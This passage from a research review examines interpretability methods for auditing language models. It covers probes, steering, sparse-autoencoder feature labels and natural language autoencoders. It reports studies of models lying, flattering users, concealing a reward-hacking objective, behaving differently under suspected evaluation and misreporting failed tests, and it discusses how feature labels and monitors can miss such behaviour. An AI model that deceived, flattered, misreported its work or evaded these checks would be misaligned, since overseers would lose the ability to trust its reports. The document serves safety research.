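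Auditors mostly worry about models that deceive without being told to, but researchers mostly study models they have told to deceive. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B, using scenarios that gave the model a reason to mislead someone for the uninstructed cases. While the model was answering, its internal directions for instructed and uninstructed deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication (stating something false) and 0.44 for omission (leaving out something important), compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. A probe trained on uninstructed deception classified instructed cases with 98% accuracy, and the best probe trained on instructed deception classified uninstructed cases with 89% accuracy.

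The finer categories transferred much less well. Luikham trained a probe on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty, but the probe identified only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of uninstructed omissions.

The best place to detect deception also differed from the best place to influence it. Steering worked best with directions taken from the end of the prompt, just before the model began to answer. Adding the instructed fabrication direction from that point raised the average fabrication score on uninstructed prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100. But a probe for uninstructed deception at the same point was right only 53% of the time. The instructed and uninstructed directions also had almost nothing in common there, at least in the layer where probes worked best. So finding a direction that induces deception doesn't necessarily give an auditor a way to detect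 it. These results come from one model, and other models produced the scenarios and scores.

### When the probe reads the words

Apparent evidence that lies share one internal state could come from how the lies are phrased. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe built on the Qwen model family detected lies in two other families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and still worked when the template used to elicit the lie or the language changed. That would be hard to explain if each model had its own unrelated way of lying. But a probe that works across templates may still depend on something other than deceit that the lies have in common.

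Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *The Geometry of Lies*, using lies about what a model knows. Their examples came from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers produced by four open models. In its hardest dataset, a model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question, although researchers have shown that it does. Nearly all the lies are denials of knowledge, so checking only whether an answer contains a denial separates lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.916.

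Al Zami and colleagues built persona directions by having each model play deceptive and honest characters and taking the difference between the average activations. They then kept only the answers that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama 3.3 70B, that left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. On Llama and Qwen, their three main persona directions separated these identically worded lies and denials no better than random directions can. On Gemma they reached only the edge of the random range, and on Mistral one of them clearly exceeded it.

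A different direction did somewhat better. The researchers took questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, put the same scripted denial after each, and subtracted the average activations. This "knowledge direction" separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, barely did so on a third, and failed on the fourth. It doesn't represent lying, because a model also knows the answer when it answers honestly. To identify a lie, an auditor also has to check that the model denies knowing the answer. This fits Angelou and Smith's suggestion that deception may be made of simpler states, each of which also occurs in honest conversations.

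Other kinds of lying remain hard to compare. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports that steering can separately increase or suppress white lies, malicious lies, lies of commission and lies of omission. But its method treats white and malicious lies as opposite ends of one direction, and treats lies of commission and omission the same way, so it can't show whether a model represents the two kinds in each pair independently.

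The available tests also cover some kinds of deception much better than others. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all test fabrication, nine test omission, and only three touch on statements that are true but misleading. Researchers have therefore rarely measured deception such as a model writing "98 tests passed" and leaving out the two failures. Shi, Zhang and colleagues expect strategic deception to look different inside a model, because it should involve representing what the listener believes and why misleading them would help. Testing this expectation requires correctly labelled examples, which are scarce for the reasons Smith and colleagues give.

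### Sycophancy

A model shows sycophantic agreement if it agrees with a user who says that 18 − 12 = 5, although it answers 6 when asked neutrally. It shows genuine agreement if the user says 6 and it agrees. In either case it might also call the user brilliant, which is sycophantic praise. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used arithmetic problems and simple facts to look for a direction for each of these three behaviors.

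In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat in later layers. The model seems to represent agreement in general first and separate sycophantic from genuine agreement only later. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

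The researchers then steered each behaviour and measured what happened to the others. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
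| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Steering was selective in only 11% to 63% of layers, depending on the model and the behaviour. It was also less selective for agreement on a harder set of questions about popular misconceptions. Even so, these results make it hard to treat flattery and false agreement as one state. Training a model to stop flattering users might not make it any less likely to confirm their mistakes.

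The split between the two kinds of agreement is less surprising. The user's claim is true in one and false in the other, so the model's representation of truth could explain much of the split.

Earlier researchers successfully steered "sycophancy" as a whole, which is possible even if the model represents each sycophantic behaviour separately. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction averaged from mixed examples will overlap with the directions for all the behaviours in the mix, so it can change several of them at once.

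Sycophantic agreement may itself divide further. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied conversations in which a model first corrected a user's false claim, or took a neutral position on an opinion, and the user then pushed back. They compared cases where the model gave in with cases where it didn't:

| Measure | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
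|---|---|---|
| Cosine between factual and opinion steering directions | +0.84 | −0.11 |
| AUROC of factual probe on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| AUROC of factual probe on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| AUROC of opinion probe on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| AUROC of opinion probe on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Gemma appears to represent giving in about a fact and giving in about an opinion in nearly the same way. Llama appears to represent them mostly separately, and steering against each one separately reduced its opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined direction. An auditor therefore can't assume that a category that corresponds to one internal state in one model will do so in another.

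Baez and colleagues took the activations from the end of the model's reply, after it had already given in or stood firm. Gemma's high overlap could partly reflect similar phrases of concession in the two kinds of conversation, although the steering results suggest that similar phrasing is not the only cause.

### Do sycophancy and lying share machinery?

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for shared structure in a model's attention heads rather than in directions. Attention heads are small components that carry information from one position in the text to another, and a large model has thousands of them. Pandey ranked the heads in each of twelve open models by how differently they respond to true and false claims, once using prompts in which a user asserted the claim and once using bare statements for the model to evaluate. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads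 were the same in both rankings, with a median of 67%. By chance, the two lists would have shared about one head.

In Gemma 2 2B, the lists shared 13 of their top 15 heads. When Pandey silenced the shared heads, the model's rate of agreement with false claims rose from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging statements only rose from 69% to 70%. These heads evidently help the model disagree with a mistaken user. Pandey concludes that a sycophantic model detects the error and agrees anyway. In seven models, between 25% and 74% of the top heads for lying on instruction were also top heads for sycophancy.

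This is the best evidence that one mechanism contributes to several safety concepts, but "lying" is too strong a word for what most of the experiments compared. The main lying condition contrasted true statements with false ones, without requiring the model to deceive anybody. The shared mechanism is better described as detecting that a claim is false, which a model needs to do to lie or to defer to a mistaken user, but also to correct someone.

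Pandey's opinion experiments show that two behaviors can share components without sharing an internal state. Models used many of the same attention heads when agreeing with contested opinions as they did for factual errors, but the heads wrote information in nearly perpendicular directions in the two cases. This may help explain why Ying and colleagues' truth probes failed on sycophantic lying, although Pandey's own sycophancy probes detected false statements with an AUROC of 0.83–0.85 on three models and 0.61 on a fourth.

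Training can also change how unified a concept is. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes worked better on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B (AUROC 0.74) than in the chat version (0.62). Post-training apparently made the model's representation of sycophancy less similar to its representation of other falsehoods. The number of shared heads is more stable. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B differ only in post-training. Sycophantic agreement fell from 39% in the former to 3.5% in the latter, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51.

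### Evaluation awareness

A model that suspects it is being tested may represent that suspicion internally, mention it, or act differently because of it. If these went together, auditors could measure one and infer the others. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) is somewhat encouraging. It reports that a simple probe for distinguishing testing from deployment generalised well, and suggests that a fairly simple linear structure may encode this distinction.

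Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested whether what a model represents matches what it writes in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, such as one that said the model was talking to a real user and one that said it was talking to an AI evaluator. In each of six open models, the direction separated real users' prompts from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7 in the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the benchmark questions showed no sign that it thought it was being tested. Across prompts, the correlation between the score on this direction and the model's statements about being tested never exceeded 0.19.

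That low correlation is weaker evidence of a split than it looks. If only a fraction *p* of a model's answers mention a test, the rank correlation that Heidari and colleagues used can't go much above

√(3*p*(1 − *p*))

even if the probe predicts those answers perfectly. This gives about 0.41 for the model that mentioned tests most, in 6.1% of its answers, and about 0.07 for the one that mentioned them least, in 0.17%. Other models are far more talkative on the subject. Heidari and colleagues mention a frontier model that spoke of being tested so often that an outside evaluator declined to assess its alignment.

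In the models that Heidari and colleagues steered, pushing activations towards the "evaluation" side raised the average score for mentioning a test by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction can therefore influence what a model says about being tested, even though it rarely predicts when the model will mention a test.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared detection and behaviour across 37 open models. Each model judged whether a conversation came from an evaluation. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Much of this skill seems to be format recognition. On prompts that paired benchmark formatting with real uses and casual formatting with tests, the best score fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B's fell from 0.676 to 0.508. In two small Gemma models, though,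 a probe could still separate tests from deployment with an AUROC above 0.98 after rewriting had pushed the models' own judgments below chance.

Behaviour also changed, but not as a single "this is a test" state would predict. Across 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 12.2% when the prompt said the situation was real, and to 13.2% when it said a grader would assess the response. If models behaved better whenever they believed they were being tested, the two statements should have had opposite effects. Perhaps both reduced compliance by signalling that the answer matters.

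Nayan and colleagues checked 15 correlations between their measures, and only one was significant. Models that were better at spotting evaluations were more easily swayed by how a request was framed, with a correlation of −0.79 between detection and resistance to framing. An auditor who measures one form of evaluation awareness therefore learns little about most of the others.

### Power-seeking

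None of the transfer experiments described so far covers power-seeking. *Representation Engineering* (Zou and colleagues, 2023) provides some direct evidence. It used directions for morality and power to adjust Llama 2 chat models, which then played text adventure games that record how much power a player gains and how many immoral acts it commits. The models' scores changed as intended.

This is weak evidence that power-seeking is one state. The games add up several kinds of power, such as wealth and influence over other characters, so a single adjustment could lower the total without affecting every kind. The adjustment might also just make the model more cautious.

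A better test would use cases in which a model avoids being shut down, collects passwords it doesn't need, or gains influence over the people supervising it. Researchers could train a probe on one kind of case and test it on the others. They would also need harmless cases, such as a model saving notes or asking for more memory to finish a calculation. Otherwise the probe might learn to detect anything the model does because it might be useful later, which would include most competent planning.

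### Refusal and misaligned personas

For a time, refusal was the clearest example of a safety concept with a single internal counterpart. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controlled it. As Pierucci and colleagues summarise, removing the direction substantially reduced refusals, and adding it increased them. The result held across a range of open chat models. A year later, Wollschläger and colleagues reported in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that several independent directions can each control refusal in the same model.

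Both findings can be true. Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction was enough to control refusal, but other directions could each control some refusals too. Different reasons for declining may also involve different states. Luikham cites Galeone and colleagues, who found that the direction for whether a model knows about a subject was perpendicular to the one that makes it decline to answer questions about that subject.

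In 2025, Chen and colleagues developed persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. A researcher describes a trait such as sycophancy in ordinary words and derives the vector from contrasting prompts. These vectors are useful for monitoring and changing a model's character. But the method returns one vector for each description, whether or not the trait is unified, so it can't show whether one internal state stands behind the word. Vennemeyer and colleagues' results suggest that a single sycophancy vector combines at least two things.

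The features found in work on emergent misalignment are stronger evidence. In the experiments on GPT-4o described earlier, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for features whose activity changed when narrow training made the model broadly misaligned, rather than starting from a description of misbehaviour. They found several "misaligned persona" features, one of which controlled the behaviour most strongly. Separately, Soligo and colleagues found that different misaligned models converge on similar representations.

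However, these features don't match any word on a typical auditor's list. They seem to stand for a kind of character who might deceive, threaten or seek power depending on the situation. A probe for this character could help an auditor detect a model that has come to resemble a villain, but it might miss a model that misreports failed tests out of eagerness to please.

| Concept | Evidence for one state | Evidence for several | Still open |
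|---|---|---|---|
| Lying and deception | Some probes transfer between instructed and uninstructed lies, and across model families | General probes miss sycophantic lies and lies under pressure; some persona directions mainly track wording | True but misleading statements; strategic deception with reliable labels |
| Sycophancy | Factual and opinion sycophancy nearly coincide in Gemma 3 12B; false agreement and factual error detection share attention heads | Praise and agreement respond separately to steering; factual and opinion sycophancy are mostly separate in Llama 3.1 8B | Why models differ; emotional validation and other forms of deference |
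| Evaluation awareness | Simple probes separate tests from deployment, and steering changes what models say about tests | Detection, internal signals and behaviour are mostly uncorrelated across models | Whether the same split holds in frontier models |
| Power-seeking | Adjusting one set of directions changed power scores in text games | The score combines several kinds of power, which nobody has to pursue for the same reason | Whether avoiding shutdown, gathering access and gaining influence share a state |
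| Refusal | One direction can switch refusal on or off | Several independent directions can each control it | Whether different directions correspond to different reasons for refusing |
| Misaligned personas | One feature strongly controls broad misbehaviour, and different misaligned models have similar representations | Researchers found several such features in one model | Whether misbehaviour by a helpful-seeming character involves the same features |

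## Can automatic labels of features be trusted in an audit?

Researchers found the misaligned persona features in GPT-4o by checking which features changed when narrow training made the model misbehave. An auditor who has only the finished model can't make that comparison. A sparse autoencoder gives the auditor thousands or sometimes millions of unnamed features, far too many to study one by one, so auditors depend on automatic labels. These labels are informative and a good source of leads. But the usual way of scoring them doesn't test whether a feature labelled "deception" is active when the model deceives someone, which is what an auditor most needs to know.

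### How a feature gets its label

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) traces the procedure to Bills and colleagues, who automated it for single neurons in GPT-2 in 2023. Other researchers then applied it to SAE features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source version and five new ways of scoring the results.

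The software first runs a large collection of text through the model and saves the passages in which a feature is most active. This can cause a mismatch because ordinary text has many stories about liars and very few transcripts of an AI system misreporting its own work. If a feature is active in both, nearly all the saved passages will be stories. The software also leaves out passages in which the feature is only weakly active, where it may be responding to something else.

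Next, a language model reads the saved passages and describes what they have in common. This labeller has to use human words, and it can nearly always find some that sound reasonable. For example, if a feature tracks whether a grader would object to a report, the labeller might call it "criticism". The labeller also sees only the text that activates the feature, so it has to guess what the feature does inside the audited model.

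The software then scores the label by having another language model read it with some new passages and predict where the feature will be active. In one common version, the score is the correlation between the predicted strengths and the real ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that this score can't distinguish a label that describes what the feature does from one that describes something correlated with it, which may fail when the text changes. Bills and colleagues had acknowledged the problem themselves.

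Finally, the auditor searches the labels for words like "deception" and "lying". This returns features that are mostly about crime novels and misses any relevant feature with a label like "criticism". Searching by meaning instead of keyword would find synonyms, but it can't correct a wrong label.

### A label that scores 99.5% and misses 95% of lies

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 passages. An AI system tells a real lie in 100 of them, another 45 are fiction about betrayal, and the rest involve no deception. One feature is active in all 45 pieces of fiction, five of the real lies, and no other passages. The labeller calls the feature "deception", and all 50 passages fit the label.

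To score the label, another language model reads those 50 passages and 50 random ones in which the feature is inactive, and uses the label to guess which are which. It gets all the active passages right. The label is wrong about 95 of the 9,950 inactive passages, because they contain real lies, but a random sample of 50 includes very few of these:

50 × 95 / 9,950 ≈ 0.5

On average, then, the label gives the right answer for about 99.5 passages out of 100.

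An auditor who uses this feature to look for lies will find five of the 100. Its sensitivity, the probability of detecting a property when it is present, is 5%. "Betrayal in fiction" would be a more helpful label, but it fits only 45 of the 50 passages that activate the feature and scores 95%. The scoring method therefore gives a higher score to the label that is more likely to mislead an auditor.

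The obvious remedy is to test the feature on real lies and similar honest answers instead of random text. But that requires correctly labelled examples of deception, which Smith and colleagues argue researchers mostly don't have.

### Deception features during a game of deception

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, looked for this kind of failure in real models. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which players belong to secret teams. They gave each model an invented transcript of earlier rounds, in which it was the hidden leader of the Fascist team and the other players were demanding to know which side it was on. Telling the truth would probably lose the game. The rules included a law against lying, but nothing enforced it. All 38 models lied at least once. So did all six models that played a version about snails and slugs, which removed the political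 theme.

The researchers then examined some of the lies with Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Features labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of these lies. Of the features the researchers expected to be active, only "secrecy in interactions" reliably was. Even that feature may have been active because the model had been given a secret role, which it would have had even if it had told the truth.

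They also tried steering Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 features whose labels related to deception. The model went on claiming to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs, whether they turned the features up or turned them down as far as possible. Steering a feature labelled as about bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool worked for at least some topics.

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues used 149 prompts that tempted a model to trade on inside information. They averaged SAE feature activity separately for responses in which the model made the trade and those in which it refused. When they plotted the responses, the two kinds separated clearly in Llama models of two sizes. They conclude that unlabelled activations can distinguish deceptive from compliant responses, even though labelled features fail to detect lies.

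The second experiment doesn't support that contrast very well. Making an illegal trade isn't the same as lying about it, and the SAE for the smaller model did have labels. The features that best separated the two groups of responses included "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns", as you would expect if only one group contains a trade.

The researchers ran between two and 30 trials per model, too few to estimate how often each one lies, and they describe their findings as preliminary. A bluff in a party game is also a doubtful example of deception. If the models treated the game as role-play, a feature for real deception should have stayed inactive, and its label could be right. Steering may have failed because other features carry the same information as the ones the researchers suppressed. The study still gives auditors a good reason not to assume that a feature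 labelled "deception" will be active during a lie.

### Searching without the labels

Another way to find relevant features is to ignore the labels at first. An independent researcher tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that others had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal that it was doing so. The researcher used 3,573 prompts, each paired with one response that concealed the objective and one that confessed it. The researcher ran the responses through the model, averaged the activations over each one, and compared the strengths of 65,536 SAE features between the two kinds of response.

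With so many comparisons, some features will differ by chance. The researcher therefore required a *p*-value below

0.05 / 65,536 ≈ 0.00000076

and 43 features passed. On inspection, one of them was often active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on praise for the user's question followed by a change of subject. An auditor searching labels for "deception" would probably have found neither.

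But these features may reflect the wording of evasive replies rather than an intention to conceal. The model was reading prepared responses, not writing them, and the researcher didn't steer the features to see what they do. The feature that was active on praise also differed between the two kinds of response in the original Llama model, which had no hidden objective, though the difference was about half as large. Another feature showed almost no difference in the original model, so the deceptive training probably changed what that feature responds to. The whole effect disappeared when the researcher averaged over the full conversation instead of just the response.

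Comparisons like this can identify candidates that a keyword search would miss. But they have the same weakness as probes, because they need examples of the behaviour in advance.

### Random networks, weak activations and causal effects

A high label score may not even show that a feature reflects something the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models of many sizes and on copies with randomised weights, and found similar label scores in many settings. A random network has learned nothing about deception, but its activations still depend on the words it receives. So an SAE could presumably find a direction that is active on the word "betrayed", and a labeller could describe that direction accurately.

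Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks and measuring how abstract a feature is. An auditor could check whether a supposed deception feature stays active when a lie uses different words or another language. If the feature goes inactive, it was probably tracking vocabulary.

The labeller favours strong activations, so an auditor also needs to check whether the label fits weaker ones. Suppose a feature's strength ranges from 0 to 10 and the labeller saw only passages above 8. The auditor can sample passages from each part of the range, and may find that the label fits nearly every passage above 8 but hardly any between 1 and 3. If the feature is usually at 2 when the model misreports its work, the label is almost useless for interpreting those cases.

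A label can also correctly describe what activates a feature but be wrong about what the feature does. For example, "deception" might fairly summarise the passages that activate a feature whose only effect is to make the model write in the style of a thriller. Auditors can test a feature's effect by steering the model with it, but some features have little influence on behaviour. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. This could help auditors choose which features to test.

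Automatic descriptions can still be useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose individual neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions and the words they promote. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword or similarity search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Harmful text is probably easier to detect than strategic deception, because the harm tends to show in the words themselves.

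### Natural language autoencoders

A newer type of tool dispenses with the list of features and writes a description of the activation itself. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that Anthropic later used to investigate Mythos 5. An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation *a* and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate *â* of the original activation. Training rewards descriptions that make the estimate accurate, as measured by the fraction of variance explained:

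FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*a* − *â*‖²) / (average of ‖*a* − *ā*‖²)

Here *ā* is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. To make them readable, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries in which Claude imagined what a model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. A penalty then kept the verbalizer close to its initial style. In early experiments without this preparation, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their FVE kept rising.

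NLAs have helped with a case like the false test report. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a software tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the right answer, 491, without mentioning the tool's different result. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and ignored the tool's result. They mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traced how features influenced the answer, also showed the model relying on its earlier calculation. An auditor who searched the descriptions for "deception" and stopped at the first match could have concluded that the model had planned to deceive the user.

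NLAs also did better than SAEs in a test audit of a model that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in its reward system. For instance, the model added chocolate to recipes because the system supposedly favoured chocolate. Auditing agents with SAEs found features for individual habits like this one, but not the habits' common link to the reward system. Agents with an NLA could often find that link, even without access to the model's training data. However, NLAs that read a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the reward system.

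### Does a good reconstruction mean a good explanation?

Anthropic's public introduction to the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining it. In their example, the first half of a description links the activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second half interprets it as a choice to break bad news gently. The first half may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Replacing the second half with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would then change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

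Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tested something close to this by deleting individual claims from descriptions. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which is somewhat reassuring. But deleting a false claim on a related subject did more harm than deleting a false one on an unrelated subject. Šekrst and Geld argue that this is expected if the score rewards closeness rather than truth. The proportion of false claims also stayed roughly constant during training. The experiment only covered claims about the text the model had read, and nobody has an equivalent way to check claims about what the model was thinking.

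Interventions provide better evidence. Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", and this appeared in the NLA description. The researchers changed the references to rabbits into references to mice, converted both versions of the description back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then completed the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only in about half the attempts. In another experiment, the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers when a user asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the result made the model give odd numbers more often.

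Šekrst and Geld accept that these states influence the model's choices, but say the states might be, for example, representations of the instructions rather than beliefs about reward. For an auditor, it matters more that the description correctly predicted the effect of an intervention. The larger worry is that such checks are difficult for hidden objectives in real models, because nobody knows what those objectives are.

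In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests with known answers for natural language autoencoders (NLAs), using the small model Qwen3-8B. In one test, the model had to infer facts such as when a book was written or an essay writer's native language. It was nearly always more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. NLAs can therefore reveal information that a model has but can't easily report.

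The tests also supported Šekrst and Geld's objection. All the scores rose early in training, but the scores for identifying historical periods and for describing the methods behind mathematical answers later fell while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may replace information that helps an auditor with information that helps the reconstructor.

Another test examined whether NLA descriptions could be used to identify the cause of a wrong answer. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions in which a small mark indicated the right option every time except on the last question, where it indicated a wrong one. When Qwen got that question wrong, a judge had to use the NLA description to decide whether the mark was responsible. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and changes to the method didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing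 think the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark. If so, NLAs will be of limited help with deception, because Ward and colleagues define intention partly by what an agent would have done in other circumstances.

Bazzani and Mossing also used a language model as a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but using it throughout training made them vague and full of hedges, so the researchers used it only for a short final phase. The judge could check only claims about the text, so a verbalizer trained this way might seem more trustworthy without being more accurate about the audited model's reasons.

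### The Jacobian lens

Instead of paragraphs, the Jacobian lens produces a list of words. As Pierucci and colleagues describe it, it identifies internal activity that makes particular words more likely later in the model's output. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output would change if you slightly changed each input. Researchers calculate these tables at many positions in many texts and average them to get one matrix *J* for each layer. Roughly,

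word scores = *J* *a*

and the highest-scoring words are the lens's reading of the activation *a*.

Gurnee and colleagues call the part of a model's activity that the lens can read "J-space". They compare it to a global workspace, which in theories of the human mind is where information becomes available for speech and reasoning. According to Anthropic, Claude's workspace holds thoughts that don't appear in its output. In the case of the false test report, the lens might show "failed" among the top words just before the model writes that the tests passed.

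The readings can be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version called the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters and calculates a separate Jacobian for each. It combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readings, and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it was more reliable than the original at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

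### Content that has no words

Both tools can only produce descriptions in words, so it is unclear what they would output for an alien feature. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information in activations may be "unverbalizable". Their example is a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model may be unable to put the trigger into words even though other techniques can detect it. The researchers are uncertain whether an NLA would detect dangerous information of this kind, though they say this doesn't seem to have been a problem in their audits so far.

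An NLA might leave the content out. With an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, the reconstruction is missing 20–40% of the variance, and an alien feature could be in the missing part. An auditor could subtract the reconstruction from the original activation and steer with the remainder, *a* − *â*, to see whether it affects the behaviour under investigation. An effect wouldn't prove that the remainder contains an alien feature, since NLAs also omit plenty of ordinary information.

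The verbalizer could also describe the content with the nearest familiar words. If those words improved the reconstruction, training would reward them even if they misled human readers. Third, the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code in which innocuous phrases stand for something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this. Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or shuffling their paragraphs reduced the FVE only slightly, but it should have fallen much more if the code depended on exact wording.

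The Jacobian lens may be even less suited to alien features, because it detects activity that promotes particular words. It might miss a feature that changes which tool an agent uses without making any one word much more likely, or show it as a list of unrelated words. The J++ lens removes much of this kind of output, which is reasonable if the output is noise. But people judge a reading partly by whether they can understand it, so a tool improved by that standard will tend to discard whatever they can't understand.

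### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It made this change partly because models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, and partly because investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

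Lindsey says that it has been difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

This position is reasonable and consistent with how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs. They read the descriptions for recurring themes, place less weight on specific details, and confirm important findings by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best where auditors need it least. Researchers can confirm that a model planned a rhyme, but they may have nothing to check a description against when it concerns a hidden objective in a production model. A theme that appears in many descriptions could also be a repeated mistake, particularly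 if the verbalizer always substitutes the same familiar idea for an unfamiliar one.

### Reporting what the labels leave out

If some features have no close human equivalent, a fluent label can be wrong without looking wrong. Developers train labellers and verbalizers to write clear English, so these tools almost never produce a garbled description that would alert the auditor. An audit that relies on labels should therefore report how far they can be trusted.

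An auditor can measure label stability by giving several language models different samples of the passages that activate a feature and reporting how often their labels agree. If the labels disagree, the feature may mix several concepts or have no familiar meaning. Pierucci and colleagues treat unstable descriptions of a stable feature as one sign of a xeno-representation. Agreement is less informative, because models that all learned from human text may produce the same wrong label. The auditor also has to steer the feature and check what happens.

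Coverage measures how much of the model's activity has a label that passed these tests. Suppose an SAE reconstructs 80% of the variance in a model's activations, and features with well-tested labels account for 60% of what it reconstructs. Coverage is then

0.8 × 0.6 = 48%

so an auditor who searched every reliable label would have searched less than half of the model's activity at that layer. Next to that figure, "we found no deception feature" is a much more modest claim. Variance isn't the same as importance, though, and a small part of an activation may decide what the model does. Where possible, the auditor should also report how much of the behaviour under investigation changes when labelled features are suppressed.

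The labeller also needs to be able to leave a feature unlabelled. Most procedures ask for a description of every feature and produce one each time. With an "unlabelled" class, the auditor can list the features that nobody could describe reliably and rank them by their effect on the behaviour being audited. Suppose suppressing one feature makes a model stop misreporting failed tests, but three labellers call it "software errors", "deadlines" and "quotation marks". The auditor should list the feature as unlabelled, record its effect, and still monitor it.

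## What an audit shows when it finds nothing

Suppose an auditor runs a model through 1,000 coding tasks, watches every feature whose label mentions deception, and sees none of them become active. This is a negative finding. A developer might cite it in support of any of four statements, each stronger than the last:

1. No feature labelled "deception" was active.
2. The model has no deception feature.
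3. The model isn't disposed to deceive people.
4. The model is safe.

The first statement only describes measurements. To support it, auditors need a working tool, a sensible threshold for "active", and a record of which features and tasks they covered.
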